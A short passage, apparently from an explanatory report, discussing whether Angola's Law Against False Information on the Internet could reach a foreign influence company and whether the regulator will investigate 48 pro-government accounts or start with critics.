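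Afriwise's *Law Against False Information on the Internet* notes that the law also covers organisations abroad that spread content aimed at Angolans. It could therefore apply in principle to a foreign influence company, though probably not for a course that ended before the law took effect. Maka Angola asks whether the regulator will investigate a network that promotes those in power or start with their critics. The regulator could start with the 48 accounts that praised the government.
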